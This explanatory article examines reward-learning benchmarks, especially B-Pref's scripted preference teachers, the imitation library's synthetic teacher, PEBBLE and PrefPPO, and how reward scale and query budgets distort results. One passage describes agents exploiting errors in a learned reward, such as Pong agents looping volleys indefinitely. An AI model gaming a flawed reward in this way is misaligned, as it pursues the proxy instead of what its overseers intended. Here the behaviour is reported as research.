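# Benchmarks for preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning, and what they leave unmeasured

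## How a reward-learning benchmark works

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what a person wants from that person's judgements or examples, and an agent then trains on the result. Researchers use it for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg, for a robot whose goal would have to be defined in terms of its sensor readings. Most tests of these methods, however, use simulated tasks whose goal has been written as a formula, which the researchers hide from the method being tested.

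### Agents, rewards and returns

These benchmarks rely on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to the field, describes an agent acting in an environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of the environment's current state and chooses an action. The environment then changes and gives the agent a number, the reward, which rates how good the current state is. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, now usually a neural network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, sometimes with later rewards given less weight, and training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

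A driving game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) has a simple reward of minus 1 for every move, plus 1 for every coin and plus 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the episode. A drive of ten moves that picks up three coins and reaches the goal has a return of 43.

In Walker-walk, a standard task in this field, a simulated two-legged robot that moves only in a vertical plane must reach a speed of one metre per second and hold it with its torso upright. According to *Residual Reward Models* (2025), the state consists of 24 numbers (body-part orientations, torso height, velocities), an action consists of six, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps. The reward multiplies a term for standing by a term for moving forward, so a robot that lunges ahead while toppling earns little. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) gives a reward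 range of 0 to 1 per step, so the highest possible return is 1,000.

### Learning a reward from demonstrations or comparisons

Demonstrations are one source of information about an unknown reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, define it slightly more broadly, as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Many different rewards lead to the same demonstrations, as Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration because it makes every behaviour equally good. Methods therefore either add a rule for choosing among the candidate rewards or, like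 Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, keep a probability distribution over them.

Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task, and few people can steer a many-jointed robot with an inhuman body. Preference-based reinforcement learning only requires somebody who can recognise good behaviour. The person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour, called segments, and answers a query about which is better. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them, especially on robot-control tasks.

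### The preference loop

Christiano and colleagues brought this approach to deep neural networks with three processes that run side by side: the agent acts and trains, a person compares clips, and a second network learns to predict the person's answers. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark in which a program answers the queries in the person's place, arrange the same work as a loop:

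1. The agent acts under its current policy, and the method stores the states and actions.
2. The method draws pairs of segments from the store. It may pick them at random, or pick the pairs on which several copies of the reward network disagree most.
3. A teacher, human or scripted, says which segment is better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the method discards the query.
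4. The reward network, which turns a state and an action into a single number, trains until its totals for the segments agree as well as possible with the answers so far.
5. The agent trains on that number as if it were the environment's reward, and the loop starts again.

In one of B-Pref's configurations for Walker-walk, segments are 50 steps long, and the method makes 100 queries every 20,000 steps, up to a total of 1,000 queries.

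The repetition matters because a better agent reaches states that no earlier segment contained, and the reward network hasn't been trained on them. But each time the network changes, so do the rewards the agent is learning to maximize. PEBBLE, one of the two methods that Lee and colleagues test, handles this by recalculating every reward in the agent's stored experience after each update to the network.

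### From answers to a reward

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards with answers. Nearly all of this literature uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write R(A) for the sum of the learned rewards over the steps of segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The predicted chance that the teacher prefers A is

P(A) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Only the difference between the totals matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo system in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. The network then trains to make the cross-entropy loss small. For one query this is

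loss = −[y(A) ln P(A) + y(B) ln P(B)],

where y(A) is 1 and y(B) is 0 if the teacher chose A, the reverse if the teacher chose B, and both are 0.5 if the teacher called the segments equal.

Suppose a teacher compares two 50-step segments from Walker-walk. In A the robot walks steadily and the true rewards (those of the task's own formula) add up to 31; in B it staggers and they add up to 24. A teacher that always prefers the higher true total answers A. The network is trained on that answer but is not given the true totals. If, early in training, its own totals are 1.2 for A and 2.0 for B, then P(A) = 3.32 / (3.32 + 7.39) = 0.31, and the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17. Training raises the rewards that the network gives to the states and actions in A and lowers those in B. Once the totals reach 2.5 and 1.0, P(A) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. The training signal is also weaker by then, because it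 is proportional to 1 − P(A), which has fallen from 0.69 to 0.18.

Real teachers make mistakes, and under the plain formula a single wrong answer can produce a very large loss if the model gave it a very low probability. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume a 10% chance that the teacher answers at random. This keeps predicted probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, so the loss on any one answer is at most about 3.

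The answers leave much of the reward undetermined. Adding 0.1 to the learned reward at every step adds 5 to both totals and changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. A more serious problem is that the loss constrains only the totals, not how they divide among the steps. A total of 2.5 could be 0.05 at each of 50 steps, or 0.5 at five steps and zero at the rest. The agent trains on single steps, so it will learn differently from the two. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) regard this mismatch between fitting totals and training on single steps as a core limitation of existing methods. They apply the same loss to a learned advantage (how much better an action is than the policy's average) and update the policy on whole segments instead.

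### Why the reward is known, and hidden

A real person has no reward function that researchers can look up. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes the usual theory, which assumes that a person's answers come from a true reward that nobody can observe, by way of a preference model such as Bradley-Terry. People may not be able to report that reward by introspection, and it is an open question whether they have one in the form the theory needs. For example, Christiano and colleagues used 900 queries to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They had no formula for a good backflip, so they could only publish videos and let viewers judge.

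A benchmark avoids the problem by starting from a task that already has a reward, which the researchers withhold from the learner. A program answers each query immediately by adding up the true rewards in two segments and choosing the one with the larger total. The researchers also use the true reward to score the finished agent exactly. This saves a lot of human labour. The contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds over an average query. At four seconds each, 1,000 queries repeated over the ten runs that Lee and colleagues use for reliability would take about eleven hours, and that covers one method on one task with one kind of teacher. Taranovic and colleagues still used this approach in their 2026 experiments, taking labels from an oracle with access to true rewards or to estimates of future return.

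The drawback is that the benchmark makes the theory's main assumption true by construction, because a scripted teacher has a reward function and its answers follow from it.

A reward-learning benchmark consists of a set of tasks, each with its true reward; a teacher, or a demonstrator for inverse reinforcement learning; a budget that limits how many queries or demonstrations the method gets; and a score. Changing any of these can change which method ranks highest. The score is usually the trained agent's return under the true reward, scaled so that tasks can be compared. For its walking tasks, B-Pref uses normalised return, which is the agent's average return divided by that of an agent trained directly on the true reward.

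For learning from demonstrations, *IMITATION* (Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2022) provides a library of seven algorithms, three of them for inverse reinforcement learning, with scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 1. Its tasks come from seals, which the *seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes as a toolkit for methods that learn from user data, with incidental clues to the reward removed from familiar tasks. The library's scale is easy to confuse with B-Pref's. On Walker-walk, where no step has a negative reward, a robot that moves at random still collects some reward, so it scores above zero on B-Pref's scale but would score zero on the library's.

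### What one score can mix up

Suppose an agent finishes Walker-walk with a normalised return of 0.3. The network may have learned the wrong reward and misrank even ordinary segments of the kind the teacher compared, perhaps because the budget was too small. The reward may also be fine and the agent may have failed to optimise it. Gleave and colleagues call this second case a false negative of the usual evaluation method. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) makes the same criticism, that judging a reward by the agent trained on it conflates faults in the reward with faults in the policy search.

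The remaining possibility is that the agent exploited an error in the learned reward. The network fits the teacher's answers well but overrates some behaviour that the compared segments did not include, and training pushes the agent towards that behaviour because the network rates it highly. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the video game Pong when they collected all their queries at the start of training. The learned reward penalised losing a point but did not reward winning one, so some agents kept the ball in play indefinitely, in long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

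A benchmark's designers know the true reward, which helps them tell these cases apart. They can take an agent that walks well, trained on the true reward, and compare its return under the learned reward with the poor walker's. If the good walker scores higher, the poor walker has failed to optimise the learned reward. If the poor walker scores higher, the learned reward is wrong, and fresh comparisons can help show whether it is wrong in general or only in places that only the poor walker visits. Those comparisons have to include the poor walker's own behaviour. As *STARC* (2023) explains, accuracy on a fixed test set guarantees little, because optimising the reward moves the agent away from the test data. Subtracting one reward from the other at each step doesn't show whether the learned reward is at fault either, because two rewards can differ at every step and still favour the same behaviour.

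A high score can also mislead. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that can reach states A, B and C, and a user who prefers them in that order. If the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and the test records a success. But if A becomes unavailable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least. A normalised return of 1 does not mean that the learned reward is perfect, either. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on simulated robot tasks using 1,400 scripted answers per task, and these agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. The researchers tentatively suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to reward. A score above 1 therefore reflects how easily an agent trains on a reward as well as how accurate the reward is.

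The agent being scored trained alongside the reward network, through all of the network's earlier versions. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that the finished reward can fail to train a new agent from scratch, and the original agent's score may not reveal this.

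## The scripted teachers of B-Pref

Before B-Pref, researchers mostly tested preference-based methods with an oracle teacher, a program that always prefers the segment with the higher true reward. Lee and colleagues consider this unrealistic because people are irrational in many ways when they judge and report their judgements. B-Pref therefore includes SimTeacher, a ten-line algorithm that answers like the oracle by default and has five settings that change its answers in different ways.

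### How SimTeacher answers a query

SimTeacher receives two segments, A and B, together with the true reward of every step in each. It then goes through four steps in a fixed order:

1. It adds up the true rewards in each segment. If the larger total is below the skip threshold, it gives no answer and the method discards the query.
2. If the two totals differ by less than the equal threshold, it calls the segments equal.
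3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random, using the formula below for the chance that A wins.
4. With probability ε (epsilon), it reports the opposite of the preference it has just drawn.

The chance of drawing A in the third step is

P(A) = exp(β S(A)) / (exp(β S(A)) + exp(β S(B))),

where S(A) is a weighted sum of the true rewards in A:

S(A) = γ^(H−1) r(1) + γ^(H−2) r(2) + … + γ r(H−1) + r(H).

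H is the number of steps in the segment and r(t) is the true reward at step t. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with true rewards in place of learned ones and two extra constants. The rationality constant β (beta) controls how reliably the teacher picks the segment with the larger S. At β = 0 it picks at random, and as β grows without limit it always picks that segment. The discount γ (gamma) controls how much the earlier steps count. At γ = 1 all steps count equally. Below 1, the last step has full weight and each earlier step has less weight than the one after it.

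The order of the steps matters when somebody combines settings. The flip in step 4 applies only to a preference, so SimTeacher never changes an "equal" answer to a wrong one. The tests in steps 1 and 2 use undiscounted totals even when γ is below 1, so a teacher with both a discount and an equal threshold would test for equality over the whole clip but base its preferences mostly on the end.

A threshold of zero disables the equal test, because no difference is smaller than zero, but it disables the skip test only if totals cannot be negative. In a task with negative rewards, the algorithm as printed would discard any pair whose totals were both below zero, even with the oracle's settings.

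### Six teachers, one change each

B-Pref uses six versions of SimTeacher. Every version except Oracle changes one setting.

| Teacher | β | γ | ε | Skip factor | Equal factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stoc | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistake | infinite | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Equal | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Myopic | infinite | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

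The two factors set thresholds that move with the agent's performance (see below).

The paper's main text gives the Mistake teacher an error rate ε of 0.1, but the appendix gives 0. The README that Lee and colleagues published with their code confirms 0.1. The appendix value also cannot be right because ε = 0 would make Mistake identical to Oracle, and the paper reports that methods often do poorly with Mistake and fairly well with Oracle.

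The README also uses "Noisy" for the teacher that the paper calls Stoc, and it uses −1 as a code for an infinite β. Putting −1 into the formula itself would produce a teacher that usually prefers the worse segment.

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time to isolate its effect. They concede that no single change may match how people behave, and they leave it to users to build teachers that combine several. Because the settings interact, the separate results may not predict the effect of a combination. For example, in a 50-step segment with rewards between 0 and 1, S can reach 50 when γ = 1, but only about 9.9 when γ = 0.9. Adding Myopic's discount to Stoc would therefore shrink the largest possible gap between two segments about fivefold, making Stoc much noisier as well as short-sighted.

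### Stoc and the scale of the reward

Stoc makes more errors when the segments' totals are close. With β = 1, the chance that it picks the worse segment is 27% when the totals differ by 1, 12% when they differ by 2, 5% at 3 and 0.7% at 5. For the two Walker-walk segments in the earlier example, with totals of 31 and 24, the chance is about one in 1,100. The general pattern is plausible, since a person would also find two similar clips harder to rank than a clip of walking and a clip of falling.

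The formula measures the gap in the task's own reward points. If a designer multiplies every reward in a task by ten, the best behaviour stays the same, but a gap of 1 becomes a gap of 10, and Stoc's error rate on that pair falls from 27% to 0.005%. Only the product of β and the reward matters, so a value of β means little unless we know the reward's scale.

The same problem appears when researchers try to estimate β from a teacher's answers. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) proves that the answers determine β only up to a factor that depends on the gap in value between the two items. Suppose a teacher picks the worse of two items 27% of the time. Then β multiplied by the gap is ln(1/0.27 − 1), or about 1, so β is about 1 if the gap is 1 and about 0.2 if the gap is 5.

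B-Pref takes its tasks from two collections with different reward scales. The walking tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step for all but one family of tasks (*dm_control*, 2020). The robot-arm tasks come from Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks in which a simulated arm pushes, grasps and moves objects. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of Meta-World rewards. The current set, V2, runs from 0 to 10 per step. In the original set, V1, the reward for picking up an object and placing it at a goal starts slightly below zero and rises to about 1,200.

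It is not certain which set B-Pref used. McLean and colleagues report that V2 overwrote V1 at some point and that later papers compared results across the two as if they were the same. The instructions in the B-Pref README are to install Meta-World from the main branch of its code repository, with no version named, so the rewards a user gets depend on the date of installation. V2 is more likely for the original experiments, because *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021), from the same year as B-Pref, reports that Meta-World's developers had already rewritten many of the reward functions and that the current version included the new ones.

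B-Pref's segments are 50 steps long for the walking tasks and 25 for the robot-arm tasks. The table below shows how often Stoc picks the worse segment when the two segments' total rewards differ by 2% or 10% of the highest possible total. The V1 row uses the pick-and-place task because McLean and colleagues give its reward scale, though B-Pref does not include that task.

| Rewards | Highest segment total | Errors at a 2% gap | Errors at a 10% gap |
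|---|---|---|---|
| Control Suite, 0 to 1 | 50 | 27% | 0.7% |
| Meta-World V2, 0 to 10 | 250 | 0.7% | about 1 in 72 billion |
| Meta-World V1, up to about 1,200 | about 30,000 | practically never | practically never |

Neither the paper's formula nor the README's list of settings includes reward rescaling. Unless the code rescales rewards anyway, β = 1 produces a noisy teacher for the walking tasks and something closer to an oracle for the robot arm. The V2 tasks would need β = 0.2 to match the Control Suite's error rates at the same relative gaps.

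The table compares maximum totals, though, and the actual reward gaps between segments depend on what the agent does. An arm that has hardly begun to learn may collect almost no reward in either segment, and Stoc will then be noisy on Meta-World too. Lee and colleagues do not report the share of wrong answers Stoc gave on each task, which would show how noisy it was in practice. Without that number, a method's loss of performance under Stoc on Walker-walk can't be compared with its loss on a robot-arm task, because the amount of noise may have been very different in the two tasks.

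A fairly simple remedy is to tune β until a chosen share of the simulated answers agree with the reward, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) does with a target of about 95%. If every pair had the same gap, this would mean setting β to 2.94 divided by the gap, or about 0.6 for a gap of 5 and 0.12 for a gap of 25. Real pairs have many different gaps, and these change as the agent improves, so a designer would still have to choose which pairs to tune on. But the noise level would then mean the same thing in every task.

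### Mistake and Myopic

Mistake does not depend on scale in this way. It reverses the oracle's answer 10% of the time, however large the gap between the two segments' scores. Suppose the robot walks well in one segment and scores 45, while in the other it lies on the ground and scores 2. Mistake picks the fallen robot as often as it picks the lower score when the totals are 31.2 and 31.1. This seems more like a slip of the finger than a person's uncertainty, and Lee and colleagues present it as a model of accidental errors.

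Flipped answers on easy pairs cause the very large losses described earlier, about 10 if the network's totals differ by 10 in the right direction. Christiano and colleagues' safeguard, an assumed 10% chance of a random answer, covers only half of this error rate, since a random answer is right half the time. Lee and colleagues tried a related correction, training the network towards labels of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, but the gains were marginal on Walker-walk with the Mistake teacher.

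With Stoc, the share of wrong answers also depends on which pairs a method asks about. A method that looks for close pairs, where an answer might be most informative, will get more wrong answers from Stoc than a method that picks pairs at random, while Mistake gives both methods the same 10%. A comparison of two ways of choosing queries could therefore come out differently under the two teachers, even if both teachers gave the same number of wrong answers on randomly chosen pairs.

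The Myopic teacher's errors are different because they follow a rule. Lee and colleagues intend it to represent a person who mostly remembers the end of a clip. With γ = 0.9 and 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight and the first 25 carry less than 7%. In the 25-step segments of the robot-arm tasks, the last ten steps carry about 70%.

Suppose a robot produces two 50-step segments. In A, it earns 0.8 per step for 40 steps, then 0.2 per step for the last ten. In B, it earns 0.3 per step for 40 steps, then 0.7 per step for the last ten. The true totals are 34 for A and 19 for B, so Oracle prefers A. The weighted sums are about 4.1 for A and 5.6 for B, so Myopic prefers B.

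Myopic would give this answer every time. A method could reduce the effect of Stoc's or Mistake's errors by asking about the same pair repeatedly and taking the majority answer, but this would not correct Myopic's errors. Myopic is wrong only when behaviour changes within a segment. If each robot earns a steady reward throughout, discounting shrinks both sums by the same factor and preserves their order. How severe a test Myopic is therefore depends on how often the agent stumbles, recovers or finishes a task partway through a segment.

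### Skip, Equal and a moving threshold

Lee and colleagues did deal with the scale of the reward in their other two teachers. They note that a fixed threshold would be hard to standardise because each environment has its own scale, so they tie the threshold to the agent's performance:

threshold = (H / T) × average return × factor,

where H is the length of a segment, T is the length of an episode, and the average return is that of the current policy under the true reward. The factor is 0.1 in all their experiments.

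If a Walker-walk agent has an average return of 600 over 1,000 steps, an average 50-step segment of its behaviour earns 50/1,000 × 600 = 30. The threshold is a tenth of this, or 3. The Skip teacher discards a query if each segment's rewards total less than 3, and the Equal teacher calls two segments equal if their totals differ by less than 3. If a designer multiplied all the rewards by ten, the threshold would rise to 30 and the segment totals would also grow tenfold, so both teachers would respond as before.

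The adjustment works only when rewards are multiplied by a constant. Adding 1 to every reward leaves all the gaps unchanged, and in episodes of fixed length it doesn't change which behaviour is best. But it raises the average return by 1,000 and the threshold by 5, so Equal would treat many more pairs as ties. If the average return is negative, the threshold is negative too, and Equal never produces a tie. None of this affects the Control Suite, whose standard tasks have no negative rewards, but it matters to anyone who uses these teachers on other tasks.

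The threshold rises as the agent improves, so the teachers' standards change during training. When the average return is 200, the threshold is 1, and Equal prefers a segment that totals 12 to one that totals 10. At 600, it labels the same two segments equal. Near the end of training, when the return is 900, the threshold is 4.5, so Equal no longer distinguishes a very good stretch of walking that scores 46 from a good one that scores 42.

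These ties aren't transitive. With a threshold of 3, a segment with a total reward of 40 ties with one of 42.5, which ties with one of 45, but Equal prefers the 45 to the 40. The reward network can therefore still learn that the third segment is better than the first. The tie labels are somewhat inaccurate, though, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the learned totals are equal, and the true totals may differ by nearly 3.

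Skip discards pairs in which neither segment shows the desired behaviour. At an average return of 600, it discards any pair in which both segments total less than 3. It therefore rejects a comparison between a segment that scores 2.5 and one that scores 0.5, though the first is better. Once the agent walks steadily, few of its new segments will score that low, but the method may still draw pairs from early failures in its stored experience. In the training loop as the paper prints it, a skipped pair still uses one of the session's queries.

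Lee and colleagues describe Skip, in discussing their results, as leaving out queries with "similar behaviors". This doesn't match their algorithm, which uses only the better segment's total reward and ignores the gap between the two segments. If both segments show nearly identical good walking, the teacher answers as usual.

Skip and Equal never label the worse segment as better; Skip withholds some answers and Equal softens others. Stoc, Mistake and Myopic can reverse the true order, so only these three test robustness to bad labels. Lee and colleagues found that both Skip and Equal could be more useful than Oracle on a difficult four-legged walking task.

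### The synthetic teacher in the imitation library

The imitation library, introduced above for its inverse reinforcement learning methods, also implements preference-based learning and has its own scripted teacher. In the source code of imitation's *preference comparisons* module, this is a class called SyntheticGatherer. It uses the same formula as SimTeacher's third step, with four parameters that affect the answers:

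| Parameter | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| temperature | 1 | divides the totals, so it equals 1/β |
| discount_factor | 1 | weights the steps of a segment |
| sample | True | draws a definite answer; if False, returns the probability itself |
| threshold | 50 | limits the difference between totals, to avoid numerical overflow |

SyntheticGatherer's threshold stops the calculated probabilities from falling below 2 × 10^−22, which has no practical effect on which segment wins. It is unrelated to B-Pref's threshold. SyntheticGatherer has no skip test, no margin for ties and no random flips. At temperature 0 it behaves like an oracle, except that it returns 0.5 for an exact tie. Its temperature and B-Pref's β run in opposite directions, so a temperature of 0 gives perfect answers and a β of 0 gives random ones.

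Setting the library's discount to 0.9 may not reproduce B-Pref's Myopic teacher. B-Pref gives the most weight to the last steps, while a discounted return in reinforcement learning usually gives the most weight to the first. The library's documentation describes its parameter only as the factor for computing how good a fragment is.

With its default settings, SyntheticGatherer is Stoc, and it has the same problem with scale. *SyntheticGatherer often gives nearly deterministic feedback* (timokau, 2023) reports this as a bug. It lists error rates for a range of gaps between summed rewards, and notes that feedback is almost free of errors once the totals differ by more than 10 and that the totals tend to be large. According to imitation's *Preference Comparisons* page, the library's default segments are 100 steps long, so an average difference of just over 0.1 per step is enough. A researcher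 who keeps the defaults may believe that a method has coped with noisy answers when it has seen hardly any.

timokau proposed either normalising the returns or adopting teachers like those in B-Pref. The first would help. The second would help only with some of the teachers: Mistake would give a fixed rate of errors, but Stoc uses the very formula that the report complains about. The API reference for imitation still lists the same parameters and defaults, with no option to normalise.

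Setting sample to False creates the opposite problem, because the teacher returns the probability itself. No person could supply that number, and it reveals the size of the gap between the two segments' total rewards. At temperature 1, a label of 0.27 for the first segment means that its total is 1 point lower than the second's, whereas an Oracle label would reveal only that it is lower. Scores from an experiment with these labels are therefore not comparable with scores from the same number of ordinary comparisons.

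### Every answer comes from the true reward

In all of these settings, the teacher's answers depend on the true reward. Even the Mistake teacher computes the correct answer before introducing an error, so a "wrong" answer in B-Pref is always one that disagrees with the task's reward function.

This makes learning easier. The answers of Oracle, Stoc and Mistake depend only on each segment's total reward, which matches the assumption built into the reward network. Stoc also follows the same probability model as the network. The match is imperfect only because, to make training more stable, Lee and colleagues limit the network's output to between −1 and 1 per step. The learned totals of two 25-step segments can therefore differ by at most 50, while the true totals in a Meta-World V2 task can differ by up to 250.

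Scripted teachers also compare exact rewards, so Oracle can distinguish a clip that totals 31.00 from one that totals 30.99, although the two might look identical on a screen. None of the six stores a record of earlier queries, so apart from the moving threshold in Skip and Equal, a teacher treats a pair the same way at the start of training as after a thousand comparisons.

The most basic limit of a scripted teacher is that its preferences cannot reflect anything outside the formula. Walker-walk rewards speed, height and an upright torso. Two robots that match on all of these earn the same total, even if one strides smoothly and the other drags a leg. A person might well prefer the smooth one, but no combination of SimTeacher's five settings would produce that preference consistently.

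## B-Pref's tasks, query budgets and results

B-Pref pairs its scripted teachers with four tasks. Two are walking tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite: Walker-walk, the two-legged task used as an example so far, and Quadruped-walk, which uses a four-legged robot. The other two are Meta-World tasks in which a robot arm has to press a button (Button Press) or sweep a ball into a hole (Sweep Into). Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reuse both arm tasks in *RIME* and note that the button and the ball start in random positions, so the arm can't succeed by memorising one movement.

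In all four tasks the agent receives numerical measurements instead of camera images, and the true reward is dense, meaning it rises with partial progress. Lee and colleagues chose this setup to exclude the separate problems of interpreting images and finding a reward that rarely appears. The dense reward also makes a scripted teacher more informative. Suppose the arm fails to press the button in two clips but gets closer in one. With a dense reward, the teacher prefers that clip. If only a pressed button earned reward, both clips would total zero and the teacher would have no basis for choosing between them.

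Lee and colleagues report normalised return for the walking tasks and success rate, by Meta-World's definition, for the arm tasks. In the arm tasks, the teacher still bases its answers on the dense reward. An arm that hovers beside the button might collect a fair amount of dense reward in every episode and never succeed, so a low success rate could mean that the method correctly learned a poor dense reward.

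### What the budgets would cost a person

The table converts B-Pref's query budgets into labelling time, again at four seconds per query.

| Tasks | Query budget | Queries per session | Sessions | Labelling time for one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 500 | 50 | 10 | 33 minutes |
| Walking | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1.1 hours |
| Walking | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 2.2 hours |
| Robot arm | 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 11 hours |
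| Robot arm | 20,000 | 100 | 200 | 22 hours |

Ten runs at the largest budget would take 222 hours, and repeating them for all six teachers would take about 1,330.

One person could plausibly answer all the queries budgeted for a walking task, but the arm budgets are harder to defend as a model of human feedback. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), who introduced the stronger of B-Pref's two methods in *PEBBLE*, also trained agents on their own judgements, using at most 200 queries and an hour of a person's time per behaviour. B-Pref's arm tasks allow 50 to 100 times as many queries.

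The query budgets for the arm tasks are also large compared with the agent's experience. Each query compares two 25-step segments, so 20,000 queries cover a million steps of behaviour (counting repeats), and the agent takes a million steps over the 200 sessions. The PEBBLE paper credits the method of Christiano and colleagues with needing feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience. Results from the arm tasks therefore provide little evidence about learning from scarce feedback.

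### How PEBBLE and PrefPPO train

PEBBLE extends the basic preference loop by having the agent explore before it gets any feedback and by recalculating old rewards. For the first 10,000 steps the agent has no teacher, and its reward is log ‖s − s(k)‖, where s is the current state and s(k) is its k-th nearest neighbour among the states visited so far. States unlike any earlier ones earn the most, so the agent learns to move in varied ways. Without this exploration, the first clips would mostly show an untrained robot flailing, and comparing them would give the reward networks little information about walking.

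The loop then runs as usual, with three reward networks, and PEBBLE recalculates the stored rewards after each feedback session. This matters because PEBBLE trains its agent with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. Off-policy algorithms reuse stored experience many times, which saves a lot of simulation but requires the stored rewards to still be valid. Without recalculation, a Walker-walk run with a session every 20,000 steps would mix stored rewards from as many as ten versions of the networks by the last session.

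PrefPPO reimplements Christiano and colleagues' method with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, updates the policy and discards the batch. This means it has no old rewards to recalculate, but the agent needs far more new experience. In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues give PrefPPO a 32,000-step exploration phase too, and both methods choose queries in the same way, so the comparison is mainly between the two training algorithms.

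In the PEBBLE paper, Lee and colleagues tested the additions one at a time on Quadruped-walk with 1,400 queries. Recalculating rewards improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further. On Quadruped-walk and two other walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with the same budget and an oracle teacher did as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Their version of PrefPPO did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with more queries.

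Each method was compared there with its own training algorithm. B-Pref's definition of normalised return is less clear, because it divides by the return of "RL with ground truth reward" without naming the algorithm. If PrefPPO reached a return of 540 on a task where, with the true reward, PPO reached 600 and SAC reached 900, it would score 0.9 relative to PPO and 0.6 relative to SAC. The first score measures how much return is lost by learning the reward, while the second also includes PPO's weakness on that task.

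### The main results

Lee and colleagues ran each combination ten times and reported the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. This limits the effect of a single outlier, but it can hide occasional failures. If eight runs reach 0.9 and two never learn to walk and score 0, the ordinary mean is 0.72 but the interquartile mean is still 0.9. The supplement to B-Pref has the ordinary means, which are more useful to someone training only one agent.

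PEBBLE beat PrefPPO in most environments, by especially large margins on the arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the Oracle, Skip and Equal teachers but often did poorly with Mistake and Stoc.

Lee and colleagues present these results as charts. Cheng and colleagues later ran PEBBLE with four of the teachers and published numerical means and standard deviations over five runs. They replaced Sweep Into with Hammer, in which the arm hammers a screw into a wall.

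| Task | Oracle | Equal | Skip | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk (return) | 877 ± 44 | 931 ± 18 | 904 ± 27 | 763 ± 166 |
| Quadruped-walk (return) | 620 ± 194 | 743 ± 107 | 776 ± 66 | 623 ± 200 |
| Button Press (success, %) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Hammer (success, %) | 37 ± 45 | 53 ± 34 | 55 ± 34 | 48 ± 40 |

Equal and Skip again outperform Oracle on Quadruped-walk, as they did in Lee and colleagues' results, but the evidence is fairly weak. Skip's lead over Oracle is 156 points, with a standard error of about 92. MRN, another preference-based method in the same experiment, did slightly better with Oracle than with Equal or Skip. If the effect is real, it may be because Oracle gives a definite answer even when two clips are almost identical, and the network then learns to exaggerate a trivial difference. A tie label or a discarded query avoids this.

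On Hammer, the Myopic teacher, which mostly judges the end of a clip, should not beat the perfect Oracle teacher, but its average is 11 points higher. The standard deviations are around 40, so the small sample could explain the difference. On Button Press, PEBBLE succeeds practically every time with all four teachers, so the task can separate methods only when the answers contain many errors.

### Choosing and timing the queries

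Lee and colleagues also used B-Pref to compare ways of choosing queries for PEBBLE on Quadruped-walk. Uniform sampling picks pairs at random, and disagreement sampling picks the pairs on which the reward networks disagree most. Entropy sampling draws a large random batch and keeps the pairs for which a network's predicted preference is closest to 50%. Coverage sampling doesn't use the networks' predictions. It picks pairs spread out over the batch, so that every pair in the batch is close to one the teacher sees. Two hybrids filter first by uncertainty and then by coverage.

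Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage sampling was slower to run than uniform sampling and no better. With the Equal teacher, the uncertainty-based methods received more tie labels than the others but still produced better agents. Lee and colleagues infer that queries are more informative when the networks are uncertain about them, even if the answer is a tie.

This result comes from one difficult task. In the PEBBLE paper, the same two methods brought no extra gain on Walker-walk or Cheetah-run.

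PEBBLE normally asks the same number of questions in every session. With an oracle teacher and a fixed total number of questions, Lee and colleagues tried starting with sessions twice as large and shrinking them, and starting with sessions half as large and growing them. Neither schedule gave a big gain in most of the environments. Lee and colleagues also found that softened labels barely helped against Mistake's 10% error rate, and the labels look no better at higher rates. When Cheng and colleagues raised the rate to 30%, PEBBLE's average return on Walker-walk was 431 without softened labels and 425 with them.

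### Tuning with the true reward

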